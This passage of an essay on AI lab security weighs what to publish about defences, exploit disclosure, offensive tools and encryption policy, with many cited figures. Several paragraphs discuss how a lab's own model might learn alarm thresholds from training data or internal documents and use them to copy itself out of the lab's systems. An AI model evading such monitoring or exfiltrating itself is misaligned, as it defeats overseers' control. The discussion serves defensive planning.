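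The lab could also choose a new threshold each day, at random between 5 and 15 gigabytes. Someone taking 9 gigabytes a day would have a 40% chance of setting off the alarm each day, and less than a 1% chance of going undetected for ten days. A thief who had read the range could avoid the alarm by staying just below 5 gigabytes. The lab can therefore safely publish that it monitors traffic and varies its thresholds, but it should keep the range private, along with the normal level of traffic and the way staff respond to an alarm.

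A lab should publish some parts of its staff vetting and keep others secret. Every applicant sees the questions, so a spy agency can learn them by sending one person to apply. The lab may as well publish them, together with the level of vetting that each job requires. Honest applicants can then decide whether to apply, and lawyers and security specialists can point out questions that are unfair or useless. Publication might also discourage some spies. But the lab shouldn't publish how it checks the answers, which discrepancies lead to a closer look, or which employees are under suspicion. A spy who knows that investigators telephone two former employers can arrange for accomplices to answer. Anderson's formula is little use here because it applies to very large numbers of independent flaws that can be repaired, whereas a lab has only a few hundred employees and can't repair dishonesty as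 it would a software flaw.

### When AI searches for flaws on both sides

When Anderson and Swire wrote, the effort needed to find flaws was fixed, but AI models are now greatly reducing it for everyone. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale* (2019) describes the offence-defence balance as the relative ease of attacking and defending. The question in its title is the right one here, because the balance may shift even if attackers and defenders both do ten times as much work.

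The million-flaw example gives a rough idea of what could happen. Suppose both sides multiply their hours by the same factor, and publishing the code makes each hour five times as productive for both. The table shows how many flaws the attacker would find that the defender had not already fixed.

| Work on both sides | Code hidden | Code published |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 5 |
| 10 times as much | 9 | 30 |
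| 100 times as much | 37 | 3 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.05 | Almost none |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the defender still hasn't found most of the flaws. Eventually the defender has found nearly all of them, and the attacker has almost nothing left to use. Publishing speeds up both stages. It hurts the defender until the two sides are doing about 40 times as much work as in the example, and helps after that. The figure of 40 is not a forecast, since it depends entirely on the invented inputs, but the reversal suggests that publishing could be a mistake this year and sensible a few years later.

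The optimistic part of the table could be wrong because it assumes that flaws are repaired immediately. A defender doing 100 times the work would find about 630,000 flaws, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would start ignoring the army's expert long before that. AI can write many of the repairs, but someone still has to test them, and hospitals and power companies have to install them. If finding flaws becomes easier much faster than fixing them does, defenders could spend a long time in the dangerous middle of the table.

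It also assumes that defenders need publication to read the code. That is true of many organisations that depend on the same software, but a lab can already give its own models full access to its private systems. Those models could do much of the testing that friendly outsiders would otherwise do, which weakens one of the better reasons for publishing a bespoke design. They won't replace outsiders completely, because models from a single company may well share blind spots. Anderson points out that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, and then fail quickly in the hands of someone else.

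AI may also make secrecy less valuable. A model that can work out how a finished program operates without its source code reduces λ, the extra effort that secrecy imposes on an attacker who has a copy of the program. This matters less for software that never leaves the lab.

For alarms and other hidden defences, AI mostly changes the conditions in Swire's model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an advantage for persistent operators among the features of cyber conflict. AI agents can keep doing tedious work, and a thousand of them can make small, separate probes and combine what they learn. A threshold that might have taken a human team months to work out could take them only days. The lab can use its own agents to change thresholds more often and to look for patterns across many small probes, but it will have to do so before it knows that anyone is probing.

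A lab also has to consider that its own models could read about its defences. Anything it publishes about its alarms could end up in the training data of a model that later tries to copy itself out of the lab's systems. Limited sharing doesn't solve this if the model can search the company's internal documents. The lab can describe a hardware limit in those documents without much worry, but it should keep the current alarm thresholds somewhere its models can't read.

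## Does publishing attack tools and findings do more harm than good?

Publishing a way to break into a common program endangers everyone who runs it, whereas a lab that reveals its alarm thresholds mostly endangers itself. Security researchers routinely release offensive security tools, which are programs for breaking into systems or avoiding their defences, and exploit code, which is a working demonstration of how to use a particular flaw. They have argued for years about whether to do so.

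### The dispute over offensive tools

Many people who favour publishing attack tools and findings are professional security testers. Their clients want to know whether a real attacker could get in, and testers can't find out without tools like the attacker's. They add that the best attackers already have these capabilities, so publishing mainly shows defenders what they face. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads a team at the company that simulates attacks, describes how publishing has worked. One researcher explains a technique, another builds a tool for it, a third works out how to detect it, and beginners learn the job from the results.

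Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of the incident-response firm Mandiant, points out in *Security community tools help intruders* that criminals and spies download the same tool that security testers use and attack organisations that never hired a tester. These victims can respond only if they notice the intruder, and many small organisations have nobody to do that.

Bejtlich gives three reasons for thinking releasing attack tools does harm. Attackers don't have to develop their own tools. Investigators find it harder to tell who was responsible, because anyone could have used a public tool. And a capability once limited to a few elite groups, which attack relatively few targets, becomes available to every criminal.

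The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. A simple model by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, helps to show this. An attacker can make up to κ attempts, each costing *c*. A fraction *n* of computers have the flaw, and the owners of a fraction θ of those have fixed it. If each success is worth ρ, an attack pays when the cost of getting working exploit code, *C₀*, is low enough:

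*C₀* < κ × (ρ × *n* × (1 − θ) − *c*)

Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 attempts at 10 cents each, a success is worth $5, and 20% of computers have the flaw. If owners have fixed half of those, the attacker expects 1,000 successes and earns $4,000 after paying for the attempts. An expert who can write the code for $500 will attack whether or not anyone publishes it. Someone who would otherwise have to pay $20,000 for the code will attack only if it is published for free. But if owners have fixed 90% of the vulnerable computers, the attacker earns nothing even with free code. Publication is therefore most dangerous when unskilled attackers get the code before most people have installed the fix.

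Researchers can reduce the danger by releasing a defence with the attack, as Bejtlich asks. The security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, did this with a program that altered malicious files until machine-learning antivirus software no longer detected them. According to Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, Endgame published the best defence it knew of and aimed the program at an imitation of commercial antivirus software. Elastic also recommends debating each release with people who have no stake in it. These precautions are sensible, but a published defence does little for organisations that never read about it.

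### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora and colleagues also measured attacks using 14 honeypots. These are decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to pick out. Between November 2002 and December 2003, they counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week each. They then compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change for flaws that were still secret.

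Publishing a flaw without a fix raised attacks by an average of 0.74 per computer per day. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public lowered them by 0.48. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, seemed to raise attacks by 0.25, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

These numbers are fragile. The 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons between periods, and the first three account for all of it. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. When Arora and colleagues used a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publishing raised attacks by only 0.11 a day, and fixes for published flaws also appeared to raise attacks. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since someone may publish a flaw because attackers have started using it. Decoys also don't capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which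 worry AI labs most.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers disclosed to everyone at once with flaws that they disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. According to a summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks stayed the same. Earlier attacks could still do more harm, because more computers are unprotected in the first week after disclosure than in the third month. Researchers may have chosen full disclosure for different kinds of flaw, which would make the comparison less fair.

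In a study summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records of 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose, in some cases by a factor of up to 100,000. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, but it supports both sides of the dispute, because some attackers already had the capability and many more seem to have acquired it once the flaws were public.

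### How often attacks follow exploit code

Working code gives an attacker more than a description does. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute did the analysis. When someone published exploit code before a fix existed, attacks began an average of 47 days earlier. TMCnet (2020) reports that security teams also took longer to deal with these flaws, even after the fix came out, although supporters of early release had hoped it would make companies hurry.

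Cyentia Institute's later volume, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, used data from nearly 500 organisations to test whether releasing exploits before fixes helped attackers, defenders or both. With early release, attacks came 98 days earlier, and the report concluded that the practice harms defenders. Both volumes found earlier attacks, but the estimate doubled between them, so it isn't very precise. Exploit code may also appear early because attackers are already using the flaw, in which case the code did not start the attacks. All 473 flaws in the earlier analysis had been attacked, so it can't show how often published code leads to no attack.

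Most flaws with public exploit code are not known to have been used in attacks. The security company VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws that received identifiers in 2025. It also found 884 flaws that attackers were known to have used for the first time that year, of which 47.7%, or about 422, had 2025 identifiers. Even if all 422 had exploit code, they would make up only about 4% of the 10,480 flaws. Tenable counted far fewer exploits. Of 63,862 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and September 2025, 1,665 had public exploit code and 314 had evidence of attacks, so at most 19% of the flaws with public code were known to have been attacked.

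Attackers also work without public exploit code. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) notes that about a third of the new flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit by January 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked".

Most published exploits probably do no harm, but a few may do a great deal, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. Counts of attacks also include only those that somebody noticed.

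### Who uses the public tools

In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer complained that there was very little evidence for either side of the dispute. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes a program that turned dozens of public code libraries into recognisable patterns and searched for them in a large collection of malware. The study covered 129 tools and users ranging from low-level gangs to state-backed groups, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). Weaker groups used public tools to make up for missing skills, but advanced groups adopted them too.

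Litvak also found that defenders can benefit when many attackers copy the same public code, because one detection rule can catch all of them. A group that wrote its own tool would be harder to spot.

Mandiant, now owned by Google, has followed one tool for years. BEACON is the part of Cobalt Strike that lets a tester, or an intruder, control a computer remotely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives the share of its investigations in which BEACON appeared:

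| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 28% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product, but criminals use cracked copies, so charging for a tool doesn't keep it from them. Attackers also still use public tools, even though use of Cobalt Strike has fallen since 2021. In 2025 Mandiant found part of AdaptixC2, a free testing framework, in 5% of ransomware cases. Across all its investigations, a publicly available program for controlling web servers was more common than BEACON, Cobalt Strike's backdoor.

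Mandiant sees only the organisations that call it in, and its figures don't show what intruders would have done without these tools. Bejtlich admits that even when an elite group uses a public tool, nobody can be sure whether the group ever had its own. Ransomware gangs also use ordinary software. The archiving program RAR and a standard Windows administration utility each appeared in about 7% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Attackers would still have these programs even if testers withdrew every offensive tool and they lost their existing copies.

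### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw at once and keeping it secret. Researchers tell the software's maker about the flaw before they tell the public. Some makers ignore the warning, so researchers set a deadline after which they will publish. Google generally publishes the details 90 days after notifying the maker.

Arora, Telang and Xu modelled when to disclose software flaws in 2004 and concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best. Without a disclosure deadline, a software company can leave its customers exposed for as long as it likes, but instant disclosure gives attackers the details before anyone has a fix. A follow-up study in 2005 found that companies produced fixes sooner after early disclosure. They have a financial reason to do so, since another 2005 study found that companies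 lost market value when flaws in their products became public.

*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, the Cyentia Institute's summary of Kenna's data, shows the benefit of waiting for a fix before publishing exploit code. Organisations took about a month after a fix came out to repair half of their vulnerable computers, while attacks took two and a half months to reach half their eventual spread. Attackers had the advantage for nine of the 15 months that Cyentia tracked, but for 12 when exploit code came out before the fix.

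However, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. In the honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if the fix was published too, but 40 days after if there was no fix. Mandiant reports that at least four groups had probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP released a fix in April 2025. Google's analysts then saw six more groups use it, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups. Some of the six might have found the flaw without the fix, but they could attack after April only because some customers hadn't installed it.

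AI is now making disclosure deadlines harder to set. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, tracked flaws found through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings, but by Garrity's count only 126 had led to published identifiers by about mid-year. More than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. Software maintainers need more time if one model can report thousands of flaws at once, but waiting becomes more dangerous if other models can find the same flaws. A single 90-day limit can't address both problems, so it would make sense to give the most dangerous flaws short deadlines and let the rest wait.

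AI labs could also decide whom to tell about a flaw based on who needs the warning. If only four labs use the affected software, the finder can warn them privately, and publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders. But someone who finds a flaw in a sandbox that thousands of developers use has to announce it publicly, because nobody has a list of those developers. The finder can still publish the fix and a way to detect attacks first, and hold back working attack code until most people have had time to update.

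### Training data and faster attacks

Fussell used to think that sharing attack techniques among professionals usually did more good than harm, but AI has made him doubt whether that will last. A blog post about a new technique used to help only readers who could set up a laboratory, find their own mistakes and practise. That work took time, which gave defenders a chance to catch up. Now a model can train on the post and then help someone who has never read it, even after the post is deleted.

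Fussell expects the most advanced work to move to private groups, and already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the full code. This would hurt defenders, because newcomers would find it harder to learn, and companies that build detection rules from public research would have to pay for private partnerships or do more research themselves. Keeping a technique private also does less good if a model can discover it without help, as Mythos did with many flaws.

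Nobody has measured how much published techniques add to what models can do for attackers. Condon found that much of the AI-written exploit code published in 2025 didn't work or was fake. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, didn't think AI had directly caused that year's breaches and blamed most on ordinary human and organisational failures. Models have improved a lot since, so both observations are already dated.

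There are better figures for how quickly attackers use new flaws. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports average times from Mandiant, a security company that measures them from the release of a fix. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counts serious new flaws that attackers have used.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average time from fix to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
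| Garrity: median time from publication to first known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity: share of newly attacked flaws used on or before publication day | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7: serious new flaws used in attacks | 71 (2024) | 146 (2025) |

The negative number means that attacks began, on average, a week before a fix existed. Publishers of exploit code probably deserve only part of the blame, since attackers who use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it must have found or bought it themselves. Published code matters more for flaws that are already public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*, the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint says these make up over 80% of the exploited flaws in its database and that attackers have gained a lot from researchers' code.

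Garrity's median may also be shorter simply because attackers had more recent flaws to choose from, as the number published grew by 45% in six months. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, they had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

Garrity concluded from this that the danger from AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped. But the data end in June 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Attacks also often come months or years after a flaw is published. Defenders can't safely wait for better data, and the US government's cybersecurity agency now advises fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

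### Does Ladish's 2022 view still hold?

In 2022 Ladish wasn't very worried that people who learned to hack to protect AI would use their skills to do harm, because attack skills were already so widespread. This still seems right for individuals. Google's analysts now track more than 5,000 groups or clusters of attackers and added 661 in 2025, so one badly chosen trainee would hardly change the total. A would-be criminal can also get much of the same help from an AI model without taking a course.

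The argument is much weaker for published tools. A trained tester has limited hours and a career to lose, but anyone can copy a tool, and a model that has learned a technique can apply it for thousands of people at once. Ladish made an exception for AI hacking tools even in 2022, and later worked on them. By the time of Filan's podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish was directing Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do as attackers.

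Attackers use only a small share of published exploits, but this doesn't show that publishing a few more would be harmless. VulnCheck's figures imply that in 2025 attackers exploited at most 4% of the flaws that had exploit code. Much of that code didn't work, and many of the flaws were probably not worth attacking. But attackers may also have lacked the labour to repair the code, choose victims and find a way to profit, and AI agents can do more and more of this work. If labour was the main limit, thousands of old exploits that went unused in 2025 could become useful to attackers, including some that their authors published on the reasonable assumption that hardly anyone would use them.

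## Does it matter that bad actors can adopt good defences?

A published defence can do harm even if it has no flaws and teaches nobody to attack. Anyone can adopt it, and some adopters will be repressive governments or careless AI developers. Better protection helps them hide what they do and makes their gains harder to reverse. The commenter who raised this argument in 2022 only sketched it, and the answer about hacking skills didn't address it.

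Better access controls might, for example, have kept the Xinjiang Police Files secret. A hacker took the files from police computers in western China, and news organisations published them in 2022. The files included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees and internal rules for guarding the camps.

The worry about irreversible gains is more speculative. Suppose a government uses a powerful model to stay in power, or a company keeps running one that its own staff think is dangerous. Outsiders might want to collect evidence or disable the system, and employees might want to leak documents. Vetting, isolated networks and two-person approval would hinder them just as they hinder thieves.

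The usual reply is that a careless developer still has its model after a theft, which only adds a second owner who may be worse. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the theft of an American company's model by a well-resourced attacker as the most worrying possibility. The reply is convincing if the likely thief is a criminal or a hostile spy agency, but it doesn't apply to a whistleblower or a journalist's source, who usually wants documents and has no use for the weights.

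Another reply is that powerful states can build their own defences, so publishing changes little for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing a control protects four labs we want to protect and that would otherwise have gone without it. Two unwelcome labs also adopt it, but each had a 90% chance of developing it anyway, so publishing adds only 0.2 protected unwelcome labs on average. Publishing would then be a mistake only if protecting an unwelcome lab did more than 20 times as much harm as protecting a welcome one did good. If the unwelcome labs could never have developed the control themselves, the threshold would be only twice as much harm.

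### When spying reassures

Another commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that espionage can lower risk. A developer that learns its competitors are far behind may be less tempted to cut corners on safety. Spying could also be an imperfect way to check whether rivals are keeping a treaty or informal agreement. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm.

The Cold War provides some support for this. In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Photographs from the first spy satellites showed that it had only a handful. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that the United States had been building things it didn't need to build, and that satellites had revealed the mistake. In 1972 the two countries agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance with arms agreements,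 and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. They evidently thought too much secrecy could be dangerous.

Learning that a rival is behind doesn't always slow a project down, though. Fear of a German atomic bomb was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Spies may also report that a rival is ahead, which would tempt a developer to cut more corners.

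*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Rivals may keep pace with the project if their espionage succeeds, but may become frightened enough to attack it if their espionage fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends security that can stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but considers it implausible to keep out the most capable states. If labs stopped at that level, rival governments could still see what they were doing, but could also steal from them.

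It may be possible to prevent most of the theft while keeping some of the reassurance, because a spy needs much less data to learn how far a lab has got than to steal its model. Under the earlier example of a data limit, about 250 kilobits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take a year, but copying a 30-kilobyte progress report would take about a second. So publishing the design of a data limit helps a rival protect its weights but hardly helps it hide its progress. Vetting staff and isolating whole research networks hide much more, so the worry about losing reassurance applies mainly to those methods.

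### The 1990s dispute over encryption

Governments have already had this argument about encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The NSA didn't want to lose access to foreign communications, and the FBI warned that terrorists, drug dealers and kidnappers could plan crimes without anyone listening. Both concerns are versions of the 2022 commenter's worry, since nobody claimed that encryption protected people poorly.

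The export rules let American companies sell software abroad fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, while customers at home could get 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a network of computers to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 300 million billion billion times as long.

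The government also tried to give people strong encryption while keeping its own access. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was designed to encrypt telephone calls, with government agencies holding copies of the keys. Few people bought it, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the part that gave the government access.

The software spread despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without bringing charges. Because the rules didn't cover printed books, supporters published the program's source code as a book that anyone could scan. Foreign companies also sold their own strong encryption, so American companies lost sales without the government gaining much control.

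In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Most of its members had security clearances and had heard the classified arguments. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on ordinary commercial encryption products.

Encryption then became part of nearly every online purchase and bank transfer. The effect on the police was small at first. American officials encountered encryption in 22 of the wiretaps that ended in 2000, and could still read the messages in all of them. In 2012 they reported for the first time that it had stopped them, in four cases, and the numbers have risen a lot since. These counts leave out wiretaps that investigators didn't request because they expected them to fail.

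Some of the harm came from ransomware, which few people had been discussing. Ransomware gangs use the same strong, public encryption to lock their victims' files. Adam Young and Moti Yung had described this kind of attack in 1996, but it became a big business only in the 2010s. This harm is part of the precedent, even though an export ban would hardly have kept encryption from criminals.

The restrictions were intended to keep foreigners' communications readable, but they also left Americans exposed, even 15 years after the government gave them up. In 2015 researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported the weak keys once required for export, and that an attacker could trick them into using those keys. Breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing time.

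The encryption precedent favours publishing, but less strongly than it first seems. Billions of people benefit from encryption, while only a few dozen organisations have frontier models to guard. Encryption is also mathematics that anyone can copy, whereas the highest levels of AI security require special buildings and vetted staff, so publishing those methods helps both friends and enemies less. Governments lost less than they had feared when encryption spread, because they could still hack phones and computers. They would have fewer alternatives against a rival lab that successfully protected everything.

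### A rival state's laboratory

A rival state's laboratory is probably the bad actor that least needs published defences. Its government can run background checks that private companies are not allowed to run, supply secure buildings and ask its own spies to test the defences. Thiergart and colleagues could not give private labs these things by publishing the SL5 Standard. China also has its own encryption standards and a large community of cryptographers.

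Chinese officials have considered stronger legal protection too. They discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak proprietary model technology, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report.

Publishing could still save such a lab time. Its engineers might save months, for example, by copying a published design for an isolated weight store instead of working out the decisions themselves. If the lab's rivals had been spying on it to judge its progress, they would lose some of that information sooner.

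Many leading Chinese labs have less use for these designs at present because they give their weights away. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. A thief has a reason to steal such a lab's weights only before their release, although its code and unpublished research remain worth protecting.

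Defences against a model that might copy itself out of the systems that run it are worth sharing even with a hostile laboratory, because containing the model protects people in every country. Methods that limit outgoing data also help with this, and the case for sharing them resembles the case for giving an enemy locks for its nuclear weapons. A government that shares these methods could collect less intelligence as a result and still benefit overall. How much it benefits depends on how likely such escapes are, which people disagree about a great deal.

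### A reckless company

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model but skips most safety tests and spends little on security. If thieves copy the model, the public has to worry about both the thieves and the company. Better security prevents the theft, but it doesn't make the company any more careful.

Adopting good defences could even make a careless company behave worse. Some safety policies make stronger security a condition of building more capable models. If published methods make that condition easier to meet, the company can move ahead sooner and point to its security as evidence of responsibility. Controls against insiders may also catch an employee who is collecting evidence for a regulator.

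A government can oversee a company in ways it can't oversee a foreign state. Courts can order the company to hand over documents, regulators can inspect it, and the law can protect employees who report dangers. None of this requires the company to have poor security. Poor security is a bad substitute for oversight because it lets in criminals and spies as readily as people with good intentions.

The bigger problem is that a reckless company may ignore the published methods. AI companies have kept their voluntary promises unevenly, and they did worst on securing model weights, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Publishing is therefore likely to have little effect here, good or bad, unless a customer, an insurer or a law makes the company act. A public standard at least gives customers, insurers and lawmakers something definite to require.

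### A criminal group

The commenter's worry is strongest for criminal groups, because breaking into their servers can do a lot of good. In 2022 the FBI got into the network of the ransomware gang Hive and stayed for about seven months. It quietly gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack, and estimated that this saved them $130 million in ransom payments. If Hive had protected its servers better, the victims would have had to pay or lose their files.

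But criminals don't usually fail for lack of published advice. After police took over the servers of LockBit, another ransomware gang, in 2024, its leader guessed that they had got in through an outdated version of PHP, a common web programming language. The leader admitted neglecting to update it, though installing updates is standard advice in introductions to computer security.

Most methods for protecting AI models would be of little use to a criminal gang. It can't run formal background checks on its recruits, and it needs an internet connection to negotiate with victims. Police can also seize its computers from the company that hosts them. The most likely exception is software that encrypts data so that even the server's owner can't read it, as some designs for running AI models privately do. If a gang rented a server with this software, police who seized it might find nothing they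 could read. Cloud companies already sell this technology, so another description from an AI lab would give gangs little extra help.

The commenter was therefore right that criminals with good security are worse than criminals without it, but this justifies withholding very few AI security methods. The case for withholding is stronger for a tool that works immediately, needs no skilled staff and hides its user from a lawful search.

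### Where rivals could cooperate

If better security makes it harder for rivals to watch each other, they could agree to show each other certain things instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with the START nuclear treaties, which relied on intensive mutual monitoring. It also argues that a site where rivals share information or carry out inspections would need very high information security. A lab that doubts its own defences has good reason to refuse inspectors, since some may be spies. An agreement between two countries to hold back a dangerous model would also be pointless if a third could easily steal it.

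Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether cooperation in each of four areas might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or get ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. The areas were verification (checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (including shared computers and research software), and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

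| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

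Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. Protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification is a little riskier, since an inspector in a data centre may learn how its security works, and a rival that helps to build the checking equipment could hide a way to cheat. To prevent such cheating, they propose developing the equipment openly and paying people who find flaws in it, so here publication protects both sides.

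They count standards for securing model weights as protocols. Each lab would keep its own security measures confidential, but rivals could work together on encryption for very large models and on common designs for the tamper-resistant devices that store keys. They could also develop ways for an outsider to check a lab's security without seeing its weights, much as nuclear inspectors check a site without learning everything about it. Countries already cooperate similarly on encryption, agreeing on standards through international bodies and building their own products.

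The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and didn't try to measure the benefits of cooperating. The four risks also leave out one that matters for the 2022 question, which is that a rival with better security may become harder to spy on or stop. Shared standards for protecting weights could be rated "minimal" in every column and still cause the harm the commenter had in mind.

Verification could make up for part of that loss. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Rival AI labs might similarly let inspectors confirm the size of a training run and nothing else. But a country can withdraw from such an agreement, as the United States did from Open Skies in 2020 and Russia did the following year. Spying doesn't need the other country's consent, so a government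 is unlikely to give it up in exchange for inspections that could end at short notice.

### Do Chinese developers use Western security standards?

Chinese safety frameworks draw on public Western work about managing risk. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable dangers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the framework recommends testing models for biological risks with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions from American researchers.

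Concordia AI and Z.ai followed this in November 2026 with *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. It cites an international risk-management standard, the EU's code of practice, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta. It also cites a list of protections against biological misuse from the Frontier Model Forum, which has no Chinese members. Because the framework is about the dangers of releasing weights, it provides little evidence about how Chinese labs protect weights from theft.

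It is less clear whether Chinese developers have adopted Western standards for protecting weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 but doesn't list the measures for each. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed safety frameworks for five Western developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though a lab could follow RAND's advice without announcing it.

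Chinese developers also have domestic rules to follow. Zhang and colleagues describe a national standard from April 2025 that covers 31 kinds of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable service. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models and fix security vulnerabilities. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that the authorities still concentrate on information security and political content. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

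Any lab can use published Western guidance on protecting model weights. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a sample *Safety Security Framework* that sets RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum for developers. If a Chinese lab used it, its unreleased models would be harder for criminals to steal. The most capable foreign spy agencies could probably still steal them, since SL3 isn't designed to stop those agencies.

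## What this means for choosing employers and collaborators

Security engineers can't stop a hostile government or a careless company from reading a published standard, but they can refuse to work for either. Refusing achieves more when the work is tailored to one employer, who then has more control over who benefits, and less as the work becomes more portable and widely published. The 2022 commenter's argument leads to roughly this conclusion, and simple arithmetic helps to test it.

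Suppose an engineer's work is worth 1 unit to the employer. Six other organisations could use the portable part, and each has a 50% chance of adopting it. If *p* is the portable share of the work, then

expected benefit to the others = 6 × 0.5 × *p* = 3*p*

employer's share of the total = 1 ÷ (1 + 3*p*)

If 20% of the work is portable, the others gain 0.6 units and the employer gets about 63% of the total. If 80% is portable, the others gain 2.4 units and the employer gets about 29%.

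Now suppose the engineer would never want to protect two of the six, so anything those two gain counts as a loss. The other four add 2*p* and these two subtract *p*, so the net total is 1 + *p*. The table gives this total and how it changes under two more pessimistic assumptions.

| Assumption | 20% portable | 80% portable |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six other organisations are harmful | 1.2 | 1.8 |
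| The same, but protecting a harmful one does five times as much harm | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Equal weights again, but the employer is harmful too | −0.8 | −0.2 |

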